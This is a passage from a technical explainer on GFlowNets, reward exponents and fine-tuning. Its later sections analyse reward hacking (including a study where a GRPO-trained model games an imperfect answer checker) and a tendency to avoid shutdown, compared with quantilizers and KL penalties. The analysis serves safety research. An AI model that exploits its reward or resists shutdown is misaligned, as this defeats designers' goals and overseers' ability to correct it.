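| 4 | 0.003 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 3.75 |
| 10 | about one in a million | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.95 |

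A plain maximiser has an average reward of 4. The shares change smoothly with β, so there is no value at which sampling turns into maximising.

The effect of a given exponent also depends on how many objects there are. *QGFN* (2024), which combines GFlowNets with ordinary reinforcement learning, gives the example of a million molecules with reward 0.9 and a dozen with reward 1. At β = 1, a perfect sampler builds one of the dozen about once in 75,000 attempts. At β = 10, which brings the running example close to maximisation, it still does so only about once in 29,000. β has to reach about 108 before half the samples come from the dozen.

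Practitioners therefore rarely leave β at 1, and *QGFN* reports that it is typically much larger. In *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023), a GFlowNet proposes orders in which a computer can run the parts of a program, and the natural reward is how much faster the program runs. Finding fast schedules with that reward took too many samples, so the method uses a temperature to concentrate sampling on the fastest ones.

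A high exponent makes training less stable and can cause the model to miss parts of the target. *Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets* (2023) addresses this by training one model on a range of exponents, so that what it learns at low exponents can help at high ones. After training, the user sets the exponent as an input, so the same model can sample broadly or nearly maximise reward, depending on that one input.

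*QGFN* sharpens the policy in another way. It illustrates the problem with two doors. The left door leads to 100 more doors, each hiding a reward of 1, and the right door leads to a single reward of 100. The total flow is 100 on each side, so a GFlowNet goes left half the time. An ordinary Q-function, which estimates the average reward after each step, gives 1 for the left door and 100 for the right.

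The method trains both a GFlowNet and a Q-function, then combines them with a setting p between 0 and 1:

- The p-greedy version takes the step with the highest Q-value with probability p, and otherwise follows the GFlowNet.
- The p-quantile version removes the fraction p of steps with the lowest Q-values, then lets the GFlowNet choose among the rest.
- The p-of-max version removes every step whose Q-value is less than p times the highest one.

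With the two doors and p = 0.5, the p-greedy version goes right 75% of the time and the p-of-max version always goes right. At p = 1, the p-greedy version doesn't use the GFlowNet and becomes an ordinary greedy agent.

When building molecules from fragments, trajectory balance had an average reward of 0.780, compared with 0.950 for p-greedy, 0.955 for p-quantile and 0.969 for p-of-max. The p-of-max samples were also slightly less similar to one another than those from trajectory balance, so the higher rewards didn't come from repeating a few molecules. But the three higher-scoring policies no longer sample in proportion to R(x)^β, so the equivalence theorem doesn't apply to them.

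Sharpening is strongest in work on language models. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) train models with up to 235 billion parameters and describe GFlowNets as sampling in proportion to reward "instead of maximizing the expected reward". In their work and that of Zhu and colleagues, the reward r is on a logarithmic scale, so the target is the pretrained model's probability multiplied by exp(βr).

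Suppose r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the pretrained model is right 1% of the time. With β = 15, the value Zhu and colleagues use, the target gives correct answers a total probability of about 99.997%, so its expected reward is almost the maximum of 1. Plain reward maximisation allows any mixture of correct answers, while the GFlowNet target keeps them in the pretrained model's proportions and so preserves their variety.

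Both methods also divide the log-probabilities in the loss by the answer's length, so that long answers don't dominate training. Liu and colleagues call this a mild approximation whose effect vanishes when answers have similar lengths, but in that case the target keeps its form and becomes much sharper. If every answer has L tokens (the word pieces that a language model writes), the loss is zero when the model's probabilities are proportional to the pretrained ones times exp(Lβr). For answers of 1,000 tokens, a β of 15 therefore acts like a β of 15,000.

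The trained models are much further from maximisation than their target distributions are. Zhu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters using several values of the exponent β. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 31.3% at β = 5, 34.4% at β = 10, 35.6% at β = 15 and 35.1% at β = 30. Even at β = 5, the target distribution gives correct answers about 150 times as much weight relative to wrong ones as the pretrained model does.

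## Does sampling in proportion to reward limit reward hacking and power-seeking?

Sampling in proportion to reward limits reward hacking only when exploits are rare and don't score far above average. Reward hacking means producing exploits, which are objects that score highly on the reward as written but fail at what its designer wanted. Proportional sampling gives little protection against power-seeking (gaining resources, keeping options open or avoiding shutdown), because a state that leads to many outcomes gets probability from all of them. The equivalence means the same is true of soft RL with the corrected reward at the same temperature.

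### How often a GFlowNet picks an exploit

Suppose a GFlowNet chooses among a million ordinary objects with reward 1 each and ten exploits with reward 10 each. The exploits have a total reward of 100, compared with 1,000,000 for the ordinary objects. A perfect sampler therefore builds an exploit about 0.01% of the time, while a plain maximiser always builds one.

The exploits' share rises quickly with the reward exponent β. It is 50% at β = 5 and 99.9% at β = 8, a value within the range practitioners use. The share also rises with the size of the error. If each exploit scores a million instead of ten, a perfect sampler builds one 91% of the time even at β = 1.

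If there are f exploits for every ordinary object, and each exploit scores s times as much as an ordinary object, the odds of building an exploit are f × s^β. At β = 8, making exploits a thousand times rarer offsets only a 2.4-fold increase in their score.

The risk also depends on how the user handles the samples. In the original case, a batch of 10,000 samples has a 63% chance of containing at least one exploit. A chemist who tests the whole batch wastes one test in 10,000 on an exploit, on average. Someone who keeps only the highest-scoring sample gets an exploit 63% of the time, because choosing by score after sampling restores much of the maximisation.

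When a pretrained model is fine-tuned, the target distribution is proportional to the model's original probabilities multiplied by exp(r/α), where r is the reward on a logarithmic scale and α is the temperature. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on preventing reward hacking in image generators, points out that if the reward ranks two images wrongly, this target shifts probability towards the worse one. If the pretrained model makes both equally often and the worse one scores 0.5 higher, the optimal model at α = 0.1 makes the worse one e⁵, or about 148, times as often as the better one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly finds that the loss from optimising an imperfect reward depends on the exponential of the error divided by the temperature, so the loss can grow much faster than the error.

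### A bound on expected harm

We can compare a GFlowNet with a program that picks one of the N objects uniformly at random. Let h(x) ≥ 0 be the harm from building x, and let R̄ = Z/N be the average reward. The GFlowNet builds x with probability

R(x)/Z = (1/N) × R(x)/R̄,

which is R(x)/R̄ times the probability under random choice. This ratio is never higher than R_max/R̄, where R_max is the highest reward of any object. Multiplying by h(x) and adding up over all objects gives

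expected harm ≤ (R_max / R̄) × expected harm of uniform random choice.

With a reward exponent, the highest and average values are those of R(x)^β.

In the illustration, random choice picks an exploit 0.001% of the time. The factor R_max/R̄ is almost exactly 10, so the GFlowNet picks one 0.01% of the time. At β = 8 the factor is about 99,900, which raises the rate to 99.9%. The bound is exact in these cases because the exploits have the highest reward. More generally, the GFlowNet's expected harm equals the expected harm of random choice plus Cov(reward, harm)/R̄. A GFlowNet is therefore more harmful than random choice only if harmful objects tend to have higher rewards.

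The bound is useless when the factor is so large that the bound allows every sample to be harmful. The factor can be as high as N, the number of objects, and a useful sampler often needs a large one. Suppose a million out of 10³⁰ objects are valid molecules with reward 1, and the rest have reward 0. Random choice almost never produces a valid molecule, toxic or not. The GFlowNet produces valid molecules, including the toxic ones, 10²⁴ times as often. If a thousand of the million are toxic, 0.1% of the samples are toxic. The bound is reassuring here only because toxic molecules are much rarer than safe valid ones.

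The factor is also hard to compute in practice. Someone who scores 1,000 random objects from the illustration has a 99% chance of seeing no exploit. They would then conclude that every reward is 1 and so the factor is 1. The true factor would be 10 if exploits score 10, and about 90,900 if they score a million.

A trained model can break the bound while its measured loss is zero. In the running example, the highest reward is 4 and the average is 8/3, so the factor is 1.5. If only B is harmful, random choice builds it a third of the time, so the bound is 1/2, and the correct sampler builds B at that rate. The faulty policy that never visits s2 builds B two-thirds of the time, because B receives part of the probability that C should have.

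### Quantilizers fix the factor in advance

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a design that also limits harm relative to a base distribution. The designer chooses a trusted base distribution over actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. The quantilizer ranks actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the guarantee that, on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most 10 times as much harm as the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times as much.

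The proof is similar to the one for GFlowNets. The key step, given in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019), is that a quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. The designer sets this factor directly, regardless of how large the scores are, whereas the factor for a GFlowNet depends on the reward function.

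This makes a large difference when the reward contains an extreme error. The table gives the probability of building an exploit in the illustration, with random choice as the quantilizer's base distribution.

| Method | Exploits score 10 | Exploits score a million |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random choice | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| GFlowNet, β = 1 | 0.01% | 91% |
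| GFlowNet, β = 8 | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| Plain maximiser | 100% | 100% |

A quantilizer also gets the highest possible average score for a given factor, because it gives the best actions as much probability as that factor allows. In the running example, a quantilizer with the same factor of 1.5 builds B and C half the time each and never builds A. Its average reward is 3.5, compared with 3.25 for the GFlowNet. The GFlowNet has the advantage of variety, since it still builds A.

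The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the base distribution. If people cause a disaster in 1% of cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one every time. If good actions are extremely rare in the base distribution, q has to be just as small to find them, so the factor 1/q is as large as for a GFlowNet. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the factors multiply. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses 20 actions separately, a particular harmful sequence could be up to 10²⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution.

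Carey shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how good an action's unscored effects can be. Suppose people choose between two actions equally often, and the unscored effects are worth +1,000 for one and −1,000 for the other. These effects average zero, so the human choices look harmless. But a method that picks the second action 60% of the time loses 200 on average, and larger effects would increase the loss without bound. Without a limit, only a method that copies the base distribution exactly has a guarantee.

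A GFlowNet's harm generally can't be bounded relative to human behaviour, because it may build objects that no person would. If the base distribution gives an action zero probability and the GFlowNet sometimes takes it, no finite factor can bound the ratio of the two probabilities. Fine-tuning a pretrained model avoids this problem, because the target multiplies the model's own probabilities. The bound on harm is then relative to the pretrained model instead of random choice, and the factor is the highest value of exp(r/α) divided by its average under that model.

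Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from the real goal. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forwards, although the goal was to keep moving forwards without falling. The others were a car on a hill and a pinball game where the player could trap the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents got high scores but did badly at the real goals, and quantilizers did better than these agents on all three tasks. Quantilizers also clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

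### When reward errors are extreme

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that penalising the KL divergence from a trusted policy may not prevent reward hacking. They model the measured reward as the true utility plus an error. If the measured reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the trusted policy. If the true utility isn't heavy-tailed, such a policy can be no more useful than the trusted one.

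The proof constructs a policy that gets extreme rewards more often. Suppose the trusted policy gets a reward above t with probability 1/t², so its reward exceeds a million once in 10¹² attempts. The new policy's reward exceeds a million once in 10,000 attempts, and it otherwise behaves like the trusted policy. Its average reward is higher by at least about 100, but its KL divergence from the trusted policy is less than 0.002. Its true utility barely changes because 99.99% of its attempts are unaffected.

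Kwa and colleagues assume that actions have deterministic outcomes and that the return depends only on the final state, which closely matches the GFlowNet setting. A plain GFlowNet also solves a KL-regularised problem. It maximises expected log reward plus entropy, and the entropy of a distribution over N objects equals log N minus its KL divergence from the uniform distribution. Since log N is constant, this is the same as maximising expected log reward minus that divergence.

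But the theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues caution that training may not find them. A GFlowNet is trained to sample from one particular distribution, proportional to the base probabilities times exp(r/α). If r is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(r/α) under the base distribution is infinite at every temperature, so the normalising constant Z is infinite and the target distribution doesn't exist. With finitely many objects, Z is finite, but a few objects with extreme rewards can dominate it. An exact sampler would then build those objects most of the time, which is worse than the rare exploits in the theorem.

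For a plain GFlowNet, r is log R(x), and taking the logarithm greatly shrinks extreme values. This gives some protection against one object getting most of the probability, but a high reward exponent β removes it. If the probability that R(x) exceeds t is 1/t², then log R(x) isn't heavy-tailed, and the average of R(x) is finite. Among a million objects with rewards like this, the best one typically gets less than 0.1% of the probability at β = 1. But the average of R(x)^β is infinite for any β of 2 or more, and at β = 8 the best object typically gets most of the probability.

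Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two reward models of the kind used to train language models. The scores of 16,000 texts from a chat model were close to a normal distribution, which isn't heavy-tailed. For one of the reward models, the scores of 30,000 random token sequences were harder to interpret. A direct search for high-scoring texts found only texts with modest scores that the chat model would almost never write. Using the best of them 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence from the chat model of about 13.

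More hopefully, they also prove that weakening the KL penalty eventually makes the true utility as high as we like if error and utility are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and utility has no upper limit. They say independence probably fails in practice, and that later reward models could have heavier tails.

Heavy tails affect quantilizers differently. Kwa and colleagues analyse an agent that picks at random among actions whose reward is above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold mostly selects actions with large errors, and their average utility approaches that of actions drawn at random from the base distribution. The 1/q limit on harm still applies.

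### Does the entropy bonus make a policy robust?

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) provides the best theoretical evidence on the other side. It shows that maximising reward plus entropy is the same as maximising the worst-case return when an adversary can change the reward within certain limits. The adversary sees the policy first, so it can target whatever the policy does most often.

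For a single choice among finitely many objects, let p be the policy and ε the adversary's budget. The adversary may replace log R(x) with any r̃(x) for which

log Σ exp( log R(x) − r̃(x) ) ≤ ε.

The adversary does the most damage by choosing r̃(x) = log R(x) − log p(x) − ε, which makes the average of r̃ under p equal to the policy's expected log reward plus its entropy, minus ε. In the running example, this worst-case average is 1.386 − ε for a policy that always builds B and 2.079 − ε for the GFlowNet target. The target does better because the adversary can't make large cuts to several rewards at once, but it only has to cut one to hurt a policy that always builds the same object.

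However, this guarantee is weak against serious exploits. No log reward can fall by more than ε, and the guarantee weakens as ε grows. Suppose that, in the original illustration, each exploit's true log reward is 1,000 lower than its score suggests. The adversary needs a budget of about 1,002 to make that change, so the theorem guarantees only an average of about −988. The actual average is about −0.1, because the GFlowNet builds an exploit once in 10,000 attempts. In this case, knowing how rarely the sampler picks an exploit is much more useful than the robustness theorem.

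Eysenbach and Levine tested reward robustness on four simulated control tasks. Policies trained with and without the entropy bonus did well on the original reward, but only those trained with the bonus did well on the worst-case reward. The worst-case reward was the original reward minus log π, whose average is the original return plus the policy's entropy. The entropy-regularised agents were trained to maximise this same quantity, so the test is weak evidence about reward hacking.

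Their tests with changed surroundings are more convincing. A simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. The agent trained with the entropy bonus had learned several routes and often got past the obstacle, while the ordinary agent almost always hit it. In a peg-insertion task, the ordinary agent failed when the hole was moved 1.5 or 2 cm in the worst direction. The entropy-trained agent could handle those shifts, but both agents failed when the hole was moved further.

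Variety helps when a route is blocked because the failure is visible and the other routes still work, but an exploit in the reward doesn't stop the agent from earning reward. The theorem for changed surroundings also applies to the reward the designer cares about, while the agent trains on a different reward that includes its logarithm. Eysenbach and Levine found robustness only with a fairly large entropy weight, whereas GFlowNet users usually choose a high reward exponent, which has the same effect as a small entropy weight.

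An earlier theorem is less informative, although it sounds stronger. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of possible rewards, some entropy-regularised problem has a robust policy as its solution. The proof takes a robust policy π and uses log π as the reward, so the policy must be found before the problem can be constructed. The same construction makes almost any policy optimal for some reward.

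### Measurements of reward hacking

A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that measure reward hacking in models trained with GFlowNet losses and compare it with reinforcement learning baselines. Zhu et al. and Liu et al. argue for their language-model methods mainly by citing accuracy and varied reasoning.

*Reward Score Matching* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It simplifies several methods for fine-tuning image generators, including one based on detailed balance, and checks whether the new versions exploit the reward more than the originals. In one test, the reward measured whether an image contained the requested objects. As that reward rose, a separate measure of how well images matched their descriptions also rose, although a measure of human preference fell slightly late in training. The paper found no evidence of excessive reward hacking compared with the original methods.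 But it compared each new version with its original, so it doesn't show whether GFlowNet losses lead to less reward hacking than reinforcement learning.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) measured severe reward hacking with reinforcement learning alone. The researchers trained a language model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used policy gradient method, and rewarded answers that an imperfect automatic checker accepted. Each run used only 320 sampled answers. The table gives test results for two starting models prepared with different mixtures of training examples.

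| Starting model | Accepted, before → after | Correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| N40 | 69.5% → 99.4% | 30.5% → 2.2% |
| N20 | 80.5% → 98.8% | 31.2% → 0.5% |

All five runs from N40 showed the same pattern. The checker accepted more answers while the model got fewer of them right.

If the reward in the N40 case depended only on acceptance, an exact GFlowNet target would keep the starting model's proportions among accepted answers, about 44% of which were correct. If every question had these proportions, a strong reward would raise accuracy from 30.5% to about 44%, but more than half of the answers would still be exploits. The exact target of KL-regularised reinforcement learning is the same, so this advantage would come from the objective and not from the GFlowNet loss. Nobody has shown that a network trained with either loss would stay close to this target.

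A fair comparison of GFlowNet training and entropy-regularised reinforcement learning would use the same imperfect reward, pretrained model and temperature for both, then measure performance on the true goal separately. The equivalence implies that the results would be the same unless at least one method failed to reach its optimum.

GFlowNet researchers recognise the problem. *Beyond the Proxy* (2025) warns that a learned reward can be wrong about objects unlike its training data and damage the GFlowNet's policy. Its method instead infers rewards for individual steps from existing examples.

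### Why a GFlowNet would tend to stay switched on

Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which leads to 99 different outcomes. All 100 outcomes have reward 1. A GFlowNet gives each a probability of 1%, so it stays on 99% of the time.

The reward correction doesn't prevent this, because it cancels only the path-count bias, and these 99 outcomes are all different.

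| What staying on leads to | Plain soft RL stays on | GFlowNet stays on |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome, by 99 routes | 99% | 50% |
| 99 different outcomes | 99% | 99% |

The result therefore depends on what the designer counts as a separate object. If each whole plan is an object, 99 plans that achieve the same thing still count as 99 objects after the correction.

A GFlowNet can need a much larger reward than a maximiser to shut down reliably. Suppose the system stays on in 99 possible outcomes, each with a reward of 1. A plain maximiser always shuts down if the reward for shutdown is slightly above 1. A GFlowNet at β = 1 needs a shutdown reward of 99 to shut down half the time, and 9,801 to do so 99% of the time. Raising the reward exponent β weakens the effect of the number of outcomes, so at β = 8 a shutdown reward of about 1.8 is enough for an even chance. But a higher β also makes the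 GFlowNet more likely to choose exploits.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that this kind of tendency is common. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing its goals can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. They take a list of utilities and consider every way of assigning them to the outcomes. If staying on leads to more outcomes than shutting down, most assignments favour staying on.

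In the paper's Pac-Man example, the player can die immediately or survive to reach a cherry or an apple, and the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximiser survives in four of the six possible orders. The paper also covers Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose each outcome with probability proportional to exp(u/α), where u is its utility. With u = log R(x), this is the GFlowNet target with β = 1/α. At α = 1, the agent survives less than 1% of the time if death has the highest utility and more than 99% of the time otherwise, so it also favours survival in four of the six orders.

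Their general result is that if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many reward assignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In the shutdown example, n is 99. Suppose the 100 outcomes are given the rewards 1 to 100 in any order. A maximiser shuts down in the 1% of assignments where shutdown has the highest reward. A GFlowNet at β = 1 favours staying on in every assignment. Even when shutdown has a reward of 100, the other rewards total 4,950, so the GFlowNet shuts down only about 2% of the time.

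This also explains why the bound on harm doesn't help with power-seeking. With equal rewards, the factor R_max/R̄ is 1, so a GFlowNet is no more likely to stay on than a program that picks outcomes at random, but that program already stays on 99% of the time.

Turner and Tadepalli's result also covers quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform over outcomes. A more cautious base distribution can make power-seeking less likely. If people would resist shutdown only once in 1,000 cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and human behaviour as its base would resist at most 1% of the time, because it can raise the probability of any behaviour by at most a factor of 10. MIRI makes a similar argument that a quantilizer would rarely seize resources if such actions are very unlikely under its base distribution. A GFlowNet fine-tuned from a model that accepts shutdown has some of the same protection,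 but the factor by which fine-tuning can raise the probability of resisting depends on the rewards and the temperature.

These theorems describe tendencies across many possible goals, so they don't show that a particular system will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results may not be a concern if a system is aligned with human interests, isn't retargetable, or is retargetable only over its immediate actions and not over final outcomes. An agent must also be able to reach those outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an older reinforcement learning algorithm never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could send it elsewhere. A GFlowNet that explores badly could have the same limitation.

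The shutdown example applies when the objects are plans or outcomes in the world. A GFlowNet that builds molecules, or theories as in Bengio's Scientist AI, may favour partial objects with many good completions, but shutdown isn't one of the options it samples from.
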